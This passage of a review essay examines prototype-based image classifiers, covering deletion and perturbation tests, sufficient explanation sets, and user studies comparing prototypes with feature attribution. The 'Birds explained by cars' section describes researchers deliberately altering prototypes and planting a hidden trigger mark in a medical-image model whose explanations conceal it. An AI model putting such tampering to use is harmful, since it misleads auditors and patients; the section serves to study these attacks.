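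Shares that add up correctly can still be misleading, as the score of 0 for "bad" in "not bad" was, so PRP has to be tested separately. Xu-Darme and colleagues compared it with the models' own boxes and with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the picture. They used a deletion test on the similarity score, masking up to 2% of the picture, or about one square of the grid. The table shows their results, converted to the average share of the score that remained, so lower is better.

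| Method | ProtoPNet, birds (%) | ProtoPNet, cars (%) | ProtoTree, birds (%) | ProtoTree, cars (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own boxes | 71.0 | 88.0 | 95.0 | 90.5 |
| SmoothGrad | 66.0 | 70.5 | 82.0 | 84.0 |
| PRP | 60.5 | 68.0 | 65.0 | 71.0 |

Masking the pixels that ProtoTree highlighted on birds hardly affected the score, so the match must have depended mostly on other pixels. ProtoPNet's boxes did better on birds, probably because its photographs were cropped to the bird, leaving little background for a box to land on.

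Misplaced boxes can make a model look worse than it is. ProtoTree's own boxes put 51.9% of the matched patches in test photographs almost entirely on the background, while PRP put only 0.5% there. In one example, ProtoTree seemed to be comparing only tree branches, but it was also using the bird. The deletion test supports PRP without using the bird's position, so it avoids the circular reasoning of trusting PRP just because its maps land on birds.

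Imprecise boxes can also hide a model's reliance on an artefact such as a watermark, as Gautam and colleagues found in work cited by Xu-Darme and colleagues. Better maps don't always remove the evidence that a model relies on the background. With VGG-19 as ProtoPNet's image network, PRP still placed 16.6% of the matched patches there.

In practice, an embedding seems to depend on much less than the whole photograph. For ProtoPNet's prototypes with a ResNet-50 network, masking less than 2% of the photograph was enough to remove four fifths of the score on average. For ProtoTree's prototypes, it took about 7%, or three to four squares of the grid. A box the size of one square would leave out much of what ProtoTree's prototypes depend on, even if it were in the right place.

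### Changing only what lies outside the box

If a box contained everything a match depends on, changing the rest of the photograph would not affect the match. Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023) test this in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*. They take the strongest prototypical part in a photograph, leave the pixels inside its box unchanged, and calculate changes to the other pixels that lower the part's score as much as possible.

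They also propose a remedy. During training, each photograph goes through the network twice, once whole and once with everything outside a part's box hidden, and a penalty discourages differences between the two maps of similarity scores. They also cover random rectangles of some training photographs with grey or noise, which pushes the network to rely on smaller areas. The table shows results on birds for ordinary training and for the best version of the remedy. TesNet is a part-prototype model that measures how far a patch's embedding extends in a prototype's direction, instead of the distance between the embedding and the prototype.

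| Model | Fall in score (%) | Accuracy before and after the change (%) | Fall in score, with remedy (%) | Accuracy before and after, with remedy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 23.7 | 76.4, 68.2 | 1.7 | 76.5, 74.0 |
| ProtoPool | 11.2 | 80.8, 76.0 | 8.4 | 81.2, 77.4 |
| ProtoTree | 6.5 | 82.5, 70.4 | 1.7 | 82.9, 78.0 |
| TesNet | 3.4 | 81.6, 75.8 | 0.1 | 82.6, 81.5 |

ProtoPNet's strongest part lost almost a quarter of its score even though nothing inside its box had changed. On average, 13.5 more parts from other species now scored higher than it did. ProtoTree's scores fell less, but it lost 12 points of accuracy, perhaps because a different result at one branch can change the whole decision.

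These numbers show how much the surroundings can influence a match, not how much they do in an ordinary photograph. The changes are calculated from the network's weights, like the noise that moved a match from a bird's head to its stomach. A small fall doesn't guarantee that the surroundings have little influence, because the search may have missed a change that would weaken the match more.

Most of the improvement for ProtoPNet came from the random rectangles. On their own they reduced the fall in score from 23.7% to 5.0% and raised ordinary accuracy to 78.6%. The double pass reduced the fall to 1.7%, but it lowered accuracy by two points and lengthened training by about 40%.

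Four of the people who developed ProtoPool also worked on the benchmark, so it is partly a response from the designers of these models. ProtoPool gained the least from the remedy. Its design favours parts that match one small area, yet its boxes moved more than those of the other three models, with or without the remedy.

### The royal beak on an emperor penguin

Even when a box is placed perfectly, the explanation may omit part of the reason for the label, because ProtoPNet displays only its strongest matches. In *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks*, Soria, Chihani and colleagues (2025) illustrate this problem using a small model that distinguishes emperor penguins from royal penguins. The model has five prototypical parts, which they name only to make the example easier to follow.

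| Prototypical part | Score in the photograph | Weight for "emperor" | Weight for "royal" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emperor's beak | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| Emperor's yellow neck patch | 3 | 10 | 0 |
| Black back and white belly | 1 | 7 | 5 |
| Royal's beak | 8 | 0 | 10 |
| Royal's yellow crests | 2 | 0 | 15 |

The total for "emperor" is 10 + 30 + 7 = 47, and the total for "royal" is 5 + 80 + 30 = 115, so the model answers "royal penguin". If it displays only its strongest match, the user sees a royal penguin's beak with a score of 8, which looks like a good reason.

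In a second photograph, the scores from top to bottom are 6, 7, 1, 8 and 2. The royal penguin's beak is again the strongest match, with a score of 8, so the user sees the same explanation. But "emperor" now gets 60 + 70 + 7 = 137 points against 115 for "royal", so the model answers "emperor" instead of "royal".

What the user lacks is a *sufficient set* of comparisons. A set *E* is sufficient for a label *c* if every input that satisfies the conditions set by *E* gets that label:

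$$\text{for every } x:\quad x \text{ satisfies the conditions of } E \ \Rightarrow\ \hat{y}(x) = c.$$

When the display lists the strongest parts in order, the conditions are that the listed parts have exactly the scores shown and that no other part scores higher than the last one listed. A sufficient set is *minimal* if removing any comparison makes it insufficient.

The royal beak alone isn't sufficient, because the other four parts could each score anything from 0 to 8. In the worst case for "royal", the two emperor parts and the belly each score 8 and the crests score 0, which gives totals of 216 for "emperor" and 120 for "royal".

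The neck patch has a score of 3, so adding it limits the scores of the other three parts to at most 3. In the worst case, "emperor" now gets 30 + 30 + 21 = 81 and "royal" gets 15 + 80 = 95. The label can no longer change, so these two comparisons form a sufficient set. The neck patch is evidence for the wrong penguin, but it completes the explanation because it limits the scores of all the remaining matches.

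### From two comparisons to hundreds

Real models need much larger sets. Soria and colleagues trained a ProtoPNet on each of seven image collections, starting with ten parts per class. They added parts to the explanation in order of score until the label was certain. The table gives the average number needed.

| Data | Correctly labelled images | Wrongly labelled images |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 8.8 | none in the sample |
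| Stanford Cars | 12.3 | 140.6 |
| CIFAR-10 (objects and animals) | 36.9 | 61.9 |
| Oxford-IIIT Pet | 67.9 | 122.8 |
| Oxford Flowers | 193.6 | 525.5 |
| CUB-200-2011 (birds) | 217.0 | 352.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 867.6 | 940.8 |

A birdwatcher would have to look at 217 matches to be certain why the model labelled a photograph correctly. ProtoQuant lost accuracy with only ten codes per species, which also suggests that a few prototypes don't fully account for a decision.

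Another method uses geometry, so that comparing a patch with one part also limits its possible similarity to every other part. If a patch is at a distance of 1 from the royal beak, and the royal beak is at a distance of 5 from the emperor beak, then the patch must be between 4 and 6 from the emperor beak. For correctly labelled birds, this method needed 671 of the 98,000 possible comparisons between a patch and a part. Counted the same way, the 217 parts of the simpler method correspond to about 10,600 comparisons. For wrongly labelled birds, the geometric method needed all 98,000.

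Soria and colleagues conclude that nearly all of ProtoPNet's original explanations are misleading for the models they trained, but their averages don't quite establish this. Many photographs of correctly labelled cars could need fewer than ten parts even though the average is 12.3, and the average for digits is below ten. The standard is also very strict. The simpler method checks every combination of scores within the limits, including some that no photograph could produce, so some of its sets are probably larger than necessary. Ten matches may also make the label very likely without making it certain.

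They respond to the complaint that nobody can read such long explanations by arguing that the length is a finding about the models, not a fault of the method. The length may also be useful. In every collection where the sample included wrong labels, those labels needed larger sets, so a system could warn the user when a label needs an unusually large set. Showing only three matching parts doesn't give the user this reason for doubt.

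### Birds explained by cars

Misplaced boxes and missing comparisons are unintentional, but someone with full access to a model can also make its prototypes misleading on purpose, as Baniecki and Biecek (2025) show in *Birds look like cars*. They altered bird classifiers built with ProtoViT, a recent transformer-based part-prototype model, so that every prototype shown was a piece of a car.

The altered models still recognised birds well. Their accuracy fell by 1.5, 2.5 and 6.7 points with three image networks, and the best one reached 85.7%. One of them correctly labelled a least auklet, and its main evidence was the resemblance between the bird's eye and a headlight, with a similarity score of 3.23 out of 4. For a lazuli bunting, it matched the blue of the bird to the blue of a car.

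These explanations are faithful in the narrow sense that the model does compare the bird with the embedding of a headlight and includes the score in the total. Being faithful by construction therefore doesn't ensure that the prototypes are relevant to the subject. A customer who receives a model with good test results and a gallery of prototypes also can't treat the results as evidence that the prototypes are relevant.

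Anyone would notice the cars, but Baniecki and Biecek also used parts of birds from species that the classifier didn't cover, and these models lost between 1.6 and 4.8 points. Most users would have no reason to suspect these parts, because one bird's wing looks much like another's and confirmation bias makes the match easy to accept.

Baniecki and Biecek also tampered with the training of PIP-Net on medical images. A small mark added to a picture could then change the diagnosis, and the explanation often didn't highlight the mark. Inspecting the model's prototypes in advance wouldn't reveal the problem, because the pictures used to illustrate them don't contain the mark. PIP-Net can abstain from making a decision, but models trained on skin lesions or bone X-rays never did so when shown photographs of birds.

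Baniecki and Biecek conclude that prototypes are a useful way to question a model, but give no more assurance that it is correct than a black box does. Their experiments show that a user can't verify a model by looking at its explanations alone. They don't show that ordinary ProtoViT models have meaningless prototypes, because the car prototypes were put there deliberately.

An auditor with access to the training data could check whether each displayed patch comes from a training photograph of the right species. This would expose both the cars and the foreign birds, but not a hidden mark. Baniecki and Biecek suggest that ProtoPDebug, a tool for correcting prototypes with human feedback, might serve as a defence. Elhadri and colleagues warn that such correction is difficult when one prototype stands for several things.

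For security, Baniecki and Biecek mainly recommend a *concept bottleneck model*, which first predicts named attributes, such as "black wing", and then predicts the species from them. It has no stored pictures to replace, and a person can compare each attribute with the photograph. But the original version needs training images labelled with the attributes, and Baniecki and Biecek knew of no research on whether someone could also hide a trigger in such a model.

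## Do people understand or decide better with prototypes than with feature importance?

Prototypes might help someone judge a single label, even though they can't certify a whole model. Suppose a bird app labels a marsh wren as a house wren. A birdwatcher may like the app's explanation, and may even be able to tell from it which species the app chose, but still record the wrong bird. So researchers have to measure separately what people prefer, how well they predict a model's output, and how often they decide correctly with the model's help. Many studies measure only preference, and many leave out feature attribution (also called feature importance), so direct comparisons are scarce.

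### Examples for pictures, highlighted words for text

In *How Can I Explain This to You?* (2020), Jeyakumar, Noor and colleagues asked paid online workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to compare explanations of models for images, text, audio and sensor data. One method showed training examples similar to the input, and the others included LIME and saliency maps. People preferred the examples for images, audio and sensor data, but they preferred LIME's highlighted words for text, where the model judged whether a passage was positive or negative.

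The exception makes sense because a highlighted "terrible" is meaningful on its own and quick to read, whereas people have to read a similar review to the end before they know what it shares with the first. In audio, by contrast, a highlighted stretch of a waveform means little to most people, but they can hear that two recordings are alike.

The workers said which explanation they found better, but that doesn't show that they learned anything true about the model from it. They also had no prototypical parts to choose from, so the result shows only that they preferred whole examples to the other options they were given.

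### What birdwatchers wanted from their app

Kim, Watkins and colleagues (2023), in *Help Me Help the AI*, did offer parts. They interviewed 20 users of Merlin, a phone app that identifies birds from photographs and recordings, for about an hour each. Seven knew little about birds and seven had years of experience or worked with birds. Each person saw three real identifications by the app: a correct one, a mistake that an experienced birder might make, and a mistake that no person would make. Each identification came with four explanations, in random order:

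- a heat map over the photograph
- similar whole photographs from the training data
- a list of named features, such as "long beak", with numbers for their weight
- boxes on the photograph, matched to parts of other birds

Fourteen of the 20 participants named the matched parts as their favourite. They liked seeing which part of their own photograph the app had matched, and several said birders think and teach the same way. Heat maps divided opinion most. Ten people found them too coarse or uninformative, often because the map simply covered the bird. But one person learned something from a map when the app mistook a marsh wren for a house wren, because the map left out the area where a marsh wren has a white eyebrow.

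All participants easily understood the whole photographs, but eight called them uninformative. The photographs gave a general impression of similarity without showing which features the app had used.

This finding is a problem for advocates of holistic explanation, who expect people to prefer comparing things as wholes. These users, who were trying to identify birds, wanted the explanation to show how much each part contributed. Their preference fits Goodman's objection that saying two things are similar is of little use until someone says in what respect. The result is compatible with the Mechanical Turk study, because people may prefer whole examples to a heat map and matched parts to both.

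The whole photographs probably fared worse in this setting than they would elsewhere, for two reasons. Merlin already shows photographs of the species it suggests, and some users preferred those because they were better pictures. Birders also learn to look for field marks, so an explanation built from parts follows the conventions of their hobby. People who compare rooms or landscapes have no standard set of parts to look for.

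The matched parts probably looked better than they would in a working app, because Kim and colleagues had no access to Merlin's model and made all four explanations by hand. Real part-prototype models sometimes put the box in the wrong place or match pieces that look nothing alike. The 14 votes were therefore for an idealized version of matched parts. Even so, users complained about clutter and about matched feet, which rarely distinguish species.

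Fourteen people also hoped the explanations would teach them to identify birds themselves. That is a good reason to want a picture of a white eyebrow, but the picture would teach them the same thing even if the model had actually responded to the background. One user worried, though, that a convincing explanation of a wrong label would teach beginners something false.

### Ratings without an alternative

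A rating is harder to interpret if people have nothing to compare the explanation with. *PiPS* (Adamczyk, Zapala and colleagues, 2026) explains models that label every pixel of a photograph, for example as "bus" or "person", by matching pieces of each labelled region to pieces of training photographs. Its online questionnaire, which used a scale from 1 to 5, received 26 valid responses.

| Question | Average rating |
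|---|---|
| Is the prototype similar to something in the photograph? | 3.15 |
| Do the prototypes in a row share a visual theme? | 3.56 |
| Can you see the prototype's feature in the photograph? | 3.60 |

All three averages are above the midpoint of 3, and Adamczyk and colleagues report that the differences are statistically significant. But they seem to have tested the ratings as if each came from a different person. The test adds up ranks, and with one rank per person, the sum for 26 people can't exceed 351 (1 + 2 + … + 26), yet the reported sums run from 3,410.5 to 5,923. One person's answers tend to resemble each other, so the real uncertainty is larger than reported. I would not rely on the result for similarity, which was only barely significant (p = 0.043).

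The paper prints heat maps from an attribution method beside the prototypes, but participants didn't rate the heat maps, so the ratings can't show whether people would have liked them more or less.

### Can people tell what a part stands for?

A matched part can only help people if they recognise what it refers to. Pardyl and colleagues tested this with 120 people for their model DisParQ. Participants saw pictures of one part and then looked for the same part among four marked regions of a new image. They chose correctly 69% of the time with DisParQ, 60% with PIP-Net and 53% with CFM, a method that learns visual concepts from a network trained on images and text. Random guessing would be correct 25% of the time. Participants also rated DisParQ's parts as the most consistent.

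This result is more informative than a rating because it measures how well people performed a task. It shows that people can often recognize the parts the model uses, though even with DisParQ they picked the wrong region almost a third of the time. It doesn't show that they could predict a label from those parts, and the study didn't include a heat map for comparison.

*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili, 2023) compared six part-prototype models on birds, cars, and a collection of cats, dogs and their wild relatives. The participants were Mechanical Turk workers who had passed a qualifying test. In one task, they saw two prototypes from different models and chose the one that marked a relevant, identifying part of the animal or car. In another, they saw two matches, each pairing a prototype with the region it had matched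 in a new image, and chose the match whose prototype and region were more alike. In both tasks they could also answer "both" or "none".

The table gives the share of prototypes and matches that people accepted. The last column comes from another task, where people guessed the model's answer. SPARROW is a version of ProtoPNet whose training discourages prototypes from resembling each other.

| Model | Prototype is clear (%) | Match looks alike (%) | Model's answer guessed (%) |
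|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 65.5 | 40.4 | 96.0 |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 60.3 | 35.0 | 89.9 |
| SPARROW | 51.8 | 36.7 | 85.4 |
| ProtoTree | 89.6 | 35.0 | not tested |
| TesNet | 95.2 | 43.0 | 92.9 |
| ProtoPool | 61.1 | 31.7 | 48.8 |

People found almost all of TesNet's prototypes clear, but accepted fewer than half of its matches. The other models did no better on matches. The task may have lowered the match figures somewhat, since people could pass over a reasonable match for a better one beside it. But the clarity task had the same format and TesNet reached 95% on it, so the format can't explain most of the gap.

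Davoodi and colleagues offer a better explanation, which is that a classifier can be right as long as the photograph is closer to the right prototype than to the others. Suppose a photograph of a wolf is at a distance of 5 from the wolf prototype and 6 from the fox prototype. The model correctly labels it a wolf, even if a person sees no resemblance to either prototype. In an extreme case, they trained TesNet with a single prototype for each of the seven groups of cats, dogs and wild relatives. It still labelled about 88% of the images correctly, although the prototypes looked very little like the regions they matched.

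### Guessing the answer without looking at the bird

People guessed ProtoPNet's answer 96% of the time even though they rejected most of its matches. They didn't need to look at the birds to do this, because the explanation listed the ten strongest matches, each with a number for its species and a percentage for the strength of the match. The instructions also explained that the model decides by how similar and how frequent the prototypes are. If seven of the ten matches are labelled "species 17", anyone can guess 17 without the pictures.

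The result shows that people can follow the last step of ProtoPNet's calculation when they have the numbers, but it doesn't show that the pictures helped. ProtoPool's parts belong to several species, so each match came with three numbers, and counting no longer gave a clear answer. With ProtoPool, people were right less than half the time.

Davoodi and colleagues also used only images for which the ten strongest prototypes were enough to reproduce the model's answer. On birds, only 12% of ProtoPool's decisions met this condition. Even its 100 strongest prototypes, about half of the total, reproduced only 39%. The 48.8% therefore comes from the cases in which ProtoPool was easiest to follow.

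Borycki and colleagues report that people using ProDG chose the right set of prototypes for an ImageNet photograph 73% of the time, compared with 57% for a similar method, EPIC, and 59% for InfoDisent. ProDG generates its pictures, and participants chose between a set that started from the categories the model responded to most and one that started from random categories. EPIC and InfoDisent don't generate pictures from category names, so their figures must come from a different task. They may even come from other studies, since the 62% given for ProtoConcepts in the same comparison for birds matches what Ma and colleagues found in their own experiment.

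The reported spreads for ProDG and EPIC, 0.44 and 0.5, are what single right-or-wrong answers would produce, while InfoDisent's spread of 0.15 looks like the variation between people's averages. It would therefore be unwise to conclude from these numbers that people understand ProDG better.

People also ranked the three methods by how well each reflected the model's decision. ProDG came first with an average rank of 1.85, followed by InfoDisent at 1.95 and EPIC at 2.20. Borycki and colleagues write that the gap of 0.10 between ProDG and InfoDisent is significant but the gap of 0.35 between ProDG and EPIC isn't. Their test applies the same threshold to every gap, so a smaller gap can't be significant when a larger one isn't, and they probably swapped the two results. They don't give the number of participants. Like the DisParQ and PiPS studies, theirs didn't ask people to judge an attribution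 method.

### Predicting a model with prototypes or with scores

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, compared how well prototypes and feature attribution help people predict a model's answers on text and tabular data. In one test, participants studied the model's answers with explanations and then predicted its answers to new inputs without explanations. In the other, they saw an input with the model's answer and predicted its answer to an edited version of that input. For example, they might see that the model calls "the movie is not that bad" positive and have to predict its answer when "not" is removed.

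Few explanations clearly helped. LIME improved people's predictions for tables, and prototypes helped people predict the effect of changing an input. The LIME result fits the argument that whole rows are hard to compare, while a score on a named column is easy to use. The prototype result is more surprising because attributions seem designed to show what a change would do, though Bilodeau and colleagues proved that many of them can't be relied on for this.

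LIME had no clear benefit for text, although it was the method people preferred there in the study by Jeyakumar and colleagues. Hase and Bansal also found that people's ratings of the explanations didn't predict how much an explanation helped.

Whole-item prototypes may be better at helping people notice when a model is in a situation it can't handle. In *Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Vamshi and Yang (2026) used a program that drives a car in a video game. Its prototypes are scenes from the game, one for each action, such as accelerating or turning left. One group of 25 people saw these scenes, while another 25 were told only that the car had learned from millions of simulations. Both groups then rated how safely the car would drive in 20 new situations.

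The groups gave similar ratings in ten ordinary situations, where the car drove safely. The other ten had new kinds of road and red obstacles, and the car failed in all of them. In those, the group without prototypes tended to overestimate the car's safety, and the group with prototypes rated it more accurately.

But every unfamiliar scene in the study was dangerous and every familiar one was safe, so people could do well just by noticing that none of the example scenes contained a red obstacle. They would have learned what the training looked like, but a few random training scenes might have taught them the same. Knowing what the training looked like is still useful when deciding whether to trust a car, and a heat map of the current scene can't show it. The study doesn't test this advantage, because no participants saw a heat map.

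### When an explanation makes decisions worse

The decision that matters to most users is whether to accept the model's label. In *The Effectiveness of Feature Attribution Methods and Its Correlation with Automatic Evaluation Scores*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) tested this with 320 lay people and 11 machine learning experts. Participants saw a photograph and the classifier's label, then accepted or rejected the label. Some also saw an attribution map, while others saw the most similar training photographs. The photographs being classified showed either general objects or dog breeds, and some had been slightly altered to fool the classifier.

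Overall, the attribution maps were no more effective than the similar photographs. On dog images, people and the classifier together did worse with the maps than the classifier did alone.

A person with more information than the machine can still make fewer correct decisions. Suppose a classifier labels 80 of 100 dogs correctly. Someone who accepts every label is right 80 times. Someone who rejects 10 of the 20 wrong labels, but also 15 of the 80 right ones, is right 10 + 65 = 75 times. An explanation helps only if it makes people reject more wrong labels than right ones.

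Similar photographs let people check the label. If the dogs in them have a different coat or muzzle from the dog being classified, people have reason to doubt the label, whereas an attribution map only highlights the dog. The photographs help only if people can see the difference, which is hard with closely related breeds.

The study also found that automatic scores for the quality of attribution maps corresponded poorly to how well people decided with them. This undermines a common defence of attribution. Software can easily test a map with deletion and similar methods, but a good result doesn't mean that the map will help its user.

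*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2022) tested matched parts in a similar way, with nearly 1,000 participants. It covered two part-prototype models, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, along with Grad-CAM and BagNet, a network that adds up evidence from small patches and can display it as a heat map. In one task, participants saw a single label with its explanation and judged whether the label was right. They found about 60% of the explanations for wrong labels convincing.

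In another task, participants saw explanations for four possible labels and had to choose the correct one. They were right only about 40% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Both prototypes and heat maps gave them some information, but far too little to catch the model's mistakes reliably.

Participants also rated how similar the prototypes looked to the regions the models had matched them to, and their judgements often differed from the models'. Davoodi and colleagues later found the same mismatch with more models. A person who thinks two matched patches look nothing alike has a reason to reject the model's label, but a poor one if correct labels also come with such matches.

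People still wanted the explanations, even though these often persuaded them of wrong answers. They said they would switch to a model without explanations only if it was roughly 6 to 11 percentage points more accurate.

None of these experiments shows that part-prototype models lead to better decisions than attribution maps do. The best evidence for explaining by comparison comes from showing people similar whole photographs, which many Merlin users found uninformative. It is quite possible that people find matched parts more satisfying but that whole photographs are at least as useful for deciding whether to accept a label. Only an experiment that tests matched parts, whole photographs and heat maps with people making the same decisions could settle this.

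### Why the results differ

The disagreement comes partly from differences between the tasks, since a method that works best for one can easily do worse on another. Merlin's users wanted to learn field marks, and a box around a bird's eyebrow is ideal for that. Someone who only has to accept or reject a label needs to notice when something is wrong, and an odd-looking set of whole photographs may be enough. Someone predicting ProtoPNet's answer from a list of species numbers needs neither the box nor the photographs.

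Expertise also affects the results. A study in *Explaining Classifications to Non Experts* (2022) used similar examples to explain how a network classified handwritten digits. Some were the familiar 0 to 9, and others were from Kannada, a language of southern India whose digits the participants couldn't read. Participants' judgements of whether the network was right, and of how helpful the examples were, changed markedly when the digits were unfamiliar.

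Prototypes are a better explanation for people who know which differences matter. Most people know how a 4 differs from a 9, so two similar 9s explain a 9 well. Someone who doesn't know the Kannada digits can't tell whether a slightly longer stroke is a quirk of handwriting or makes it a different digit. Similarly, most participants in studies of bird classifiers don't know which differences between sparrows matter. An ornithologist might find the same matches far more useful, or see at once that they make no sense.

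Knowledge of AI also matters. Kim and colleagues found that Merlin users with little background in AI were put off by numbers and calculations, while some who worked with AI asked for more of them. The same list of SHAP scores could therefore do badly with the first group and well with the second.

A study's wording can favour one method. Merlin's users were told that the red regions of a heat map were evidence for the species, but that the boxed regions in a prototype explanation were similar to parts of birds the model had seen. The second description already gives a reason, and several people complained that heat maps didn't explain "why". People may have preferred prototypes partly because of how they were described, though this isn't a flaw in the study, since both descriptions are accurate.

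The answer format also affects the results. Davoodi and colleagues criticise *HIVE* for asking people to rate similarity on a fine scale, because one person's "somewhat similar" is another person's "similar". Asking people to choose the better of two matches avoids this problem, but doesn't show whether either match is good. They therefore ran each comparison twice, once as a forced choice and once with "both" and "none" as options. People chose ProtoPNet's matches 64.5% of the time in the forced choice, but accepted only 40.4% of them when given the extra options.

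Findings differ most when studies use ratings instead of measuring performance. In Plummer and colleagues' study, people praised saliency maps of clothes but performed worse with them. Hase and Bansal found no reliable link between ratings and usefulness, and participants in *HIVE* were willing to accept a less accurate model in exchange for explanations that misled them. A study that reports only that people liked its prototypes is evidence that the explanations are pleasant to use, but it can't show that those people would notice when the model was wrong.

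## Can prototypes do without feature attribution?

A classifier can label a bird by its nearest prototype without scoring pixels, but explaining the match without scoring them is harder. ProtoPNet needs a heat map to show where a part matched, and PRP, the more accurate way to draw one, is itself a feature attribution method. Whole-item prototypes don't require locating a part, but they don't show the user which shared features mattered, as with the three sooty albatrosses. Several researchers therefore combine prototypes with feature attribution.

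### Columns that matter in both rows

In *This part looks alike this*, Karolczak and Stefanowski (2025) mark the columns of a table that are important both to an item and to its nearest prototype. They call these columns *alike parts*. Their method works on a trained model and uses an attribution method such as SHAP to score every column once for the item and once for the prototype. It squares each score and divides the result by the sum of the squares in that row, so that each row's shares add up to 1. It then multiplies the two shares for each column and marks the columns whose product is above average.

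Suppose a bank's model approves a loan, and the nearest prototype is an earlier approved applicant:

| Column | Scores (applicant, prototype) | Shares (applicant, prototype) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 4, 2 | 0.64, 0.16 | 0.102 |
| Debt | −2, −4 | 0.16, 0.64 | 0.102 |
| Savings | 2, 0 | 0.16, 0 | 0 |
| Years in job | 1, 2 | 0.04, 0.16 | 0.006 |
| Age | 0, 1 | 0, 0.04 | 0 |

The average product is 0.042, so the method marks income and debt. Savings mattered for the applicant but not for the prototype, so the method does not mark them.

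"Alike" refers to the columns' importance, not their values. In one diabetes example, the method marks glucose although the person's level is 100 and the prototype's is 152. Squaring also removes the signs, so the method would mark income even if it counted for approval in one row and against it in the other. A longer version of the work, *Alike Parts* (Karolczak and Stefanowski, 2026), has an option that keeps the signs. Both papers use the same apple as an example. The printed formula would mark only its sweetness and ripeness, but the tables in both papers also mark its size.

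Karolczak and Stefanowski also use importance to choose the prototypes. Their method minimises the distance from each item to its prototype plus *β* times the overlap in importance, which is the sum of the products above. With *β* = 1, a prototype at a distance of 0.4 with no overlap (total 0.4) is preferable to one at 0.3 with an overlap of 0.2 (total 0.5). Penalising overlap encourages variety, but it also favours prototypes that share fewer important columns with the item, which leaves fewer columns to mark. The 2025 paper nevertheless reports that the overlap tends to rise with *β*, and the formula doesn't explain why.

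The 2026 paper reports tests of the selection on six datasets with three ways of choosing prototypes, giving 18 comparisons. Agreement is how often the nearest prototype gives the same label as the original model, a random forest. With SHAP scores, agreement rose in seven comparisons, stayed the same in three and fell in eight. With Tree Interpreter, a faster attribution method for tree-based models, it rose in eight, stayed the same in three and fell in seven. On average, agreement fell by 1.3 points with SHAP and 0.4 with Tree Interpreter.

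Karolczak and Stefanowski report a positive trend (p ≈ 0.068). I get nearly the same p-value with a one-sided test that takes the better of the two attribution methods in each comparison, which gives the new selection two chances to do better. The 2025 paper reported higher accuracy in all 18 comparisons, but it searched for the best *β* in a range that included 0, the original method, so the new selection could not do worse than the original.

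The 2025 abstract also claims that the method improves users' comprehension, although the paper includes no user study. The 2026 paper more accurately calls this a hypothesis that still needs testing.

### A box on each photograph

Kenny, Delaney and Keane (2023), in *Advancing Post-Hoc Case-Based Explanation with Feature Highlighting*, highlight regions in similar training photographs. Their main method first finds the square of the network's grid that contributes most to the label. It then searches the 50 most similar training photographs for the square with the closest embedding, ignoring squares less than a fifth as important as the most important one in the same photograph. The user sees a box on each picture, much as in ProtoPNet, but the original network needs no retraining.

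The boxes can reveal a shortcut that whole photographs would leave uncertain. When a network labelled a zebra "fence", a second version of the method linked the blue background and the grass to similar regions in training photographs of fences.

To test whether the boxes affect people's judgement, Kenny and colleagues showed 163 people 24 wrongly labelled photographs, each with a similar training photograph, and eight correctly labelled ones as attention checks. Each person saw boxes on half of the wrongly labelled photographs. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that the label was correct.

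Kenny and colleagues report no overall effect of the boxes. With boxes, one set of 12 photographs received an average rating of 1.93 and the other set 1.77 (p = 0.03). But the two sets contained different photographs, and the researchers note that people rated the first set higher in general.

Kenny and colleagues separated out the ambiguous photographs, such as a pie decorated with lemons that the network had labelled "lemon". In one of the two sets, people rated these wrong labels as more correct with boxes (3.04) than without (2.83, one-tailed p = 0.036). The researchers consider this appropriate because there were lemons in the picture. That is reasonable for the pie, but the evidence for the effect is weak, since they chose the subgroup after seeing the results and a two-tailed test would not have been significant.

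Attribution can also help choose the examples without appearing in the explanation. Ford and Keane (2025), in *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions*, use it to find the regions that characterise each Kannada digit. They show three training images that closely match a typical member of the predicted class in those regions. If the prediction is wrong, the digit being classified should look noticeably different from these images.

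A study of 98 people who didn't know the script compared this with ordinary nearest neighbours. On a scale from 1 to 5, people rated wrong labels 2.49 with the new method and 2.83 with ordinary neighbours, while their ratings of correct labels hardly differed (4.33 and 4.35). The new method thus lowered confidence only in the wrong labels, as an explanation should. But this effect may owe more to showing typical digits than to attribution, and the study had no group that saw typical digits chosen without attribution. The printed ranking formula includes the new digit's predicted class but not the digit itself.

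### Typical reasons instead of typical pictures

*Prototypical concept-based explanations* (PCX) use prototypes of the model's reasons for a label. In *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary*, Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2023) treat each unit in a late layer of a network as a "concept", such as red colour or water, which people identify from example images. For every training image of a class, an attribution method scores how much each concept contributes to the label. PCX then groups these lists of scores into clusters. The centre of each cluster is a prototype, illustrated with the nearest training image.

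Suppose the typical scores for a flamingo standing in water are 0.5 for feathers, 0.3 for red and 0.2 for water, and a new photograph scores 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. Subtracting the typical scores gives 0, −0.2 and +0.2, so the network relied on red less than usual and on water more. PCX also calculates how likely the photograph's scores are for the class, and very unlikely scores trigger a warning.

Attribution clearly improved PCX's performance in a test of recognising images from a different class of the same animal family. Across three networks, its AUROC was 0.71 to 0.83 with attribution scores and 0.54 to 0.61 with the units' raw activity, which shows only that a concept is present. An AUROC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

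PCX also detects images unrelated to the training data. With networks trained on birds, its average AUROC was 0.98, compared with 0.92 for the best of three specialised methods. With networks trained on more general photographs, one of those methods did slightly better.

But the network's typical reason for a prediction can be a bad one. For the category "carton", the most important concept in the prototype was a Chinese watermark, so a carton with the watermark would pass as normal. The network had also learned to associate blur with ties, because many training pictures of ties were blurry, and PCX rated an unrelated blurry photograph as a typical tie. Someone therefore has to inspect the prototypes before trusting the warnings.

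### Axes, boundaries and populated regions

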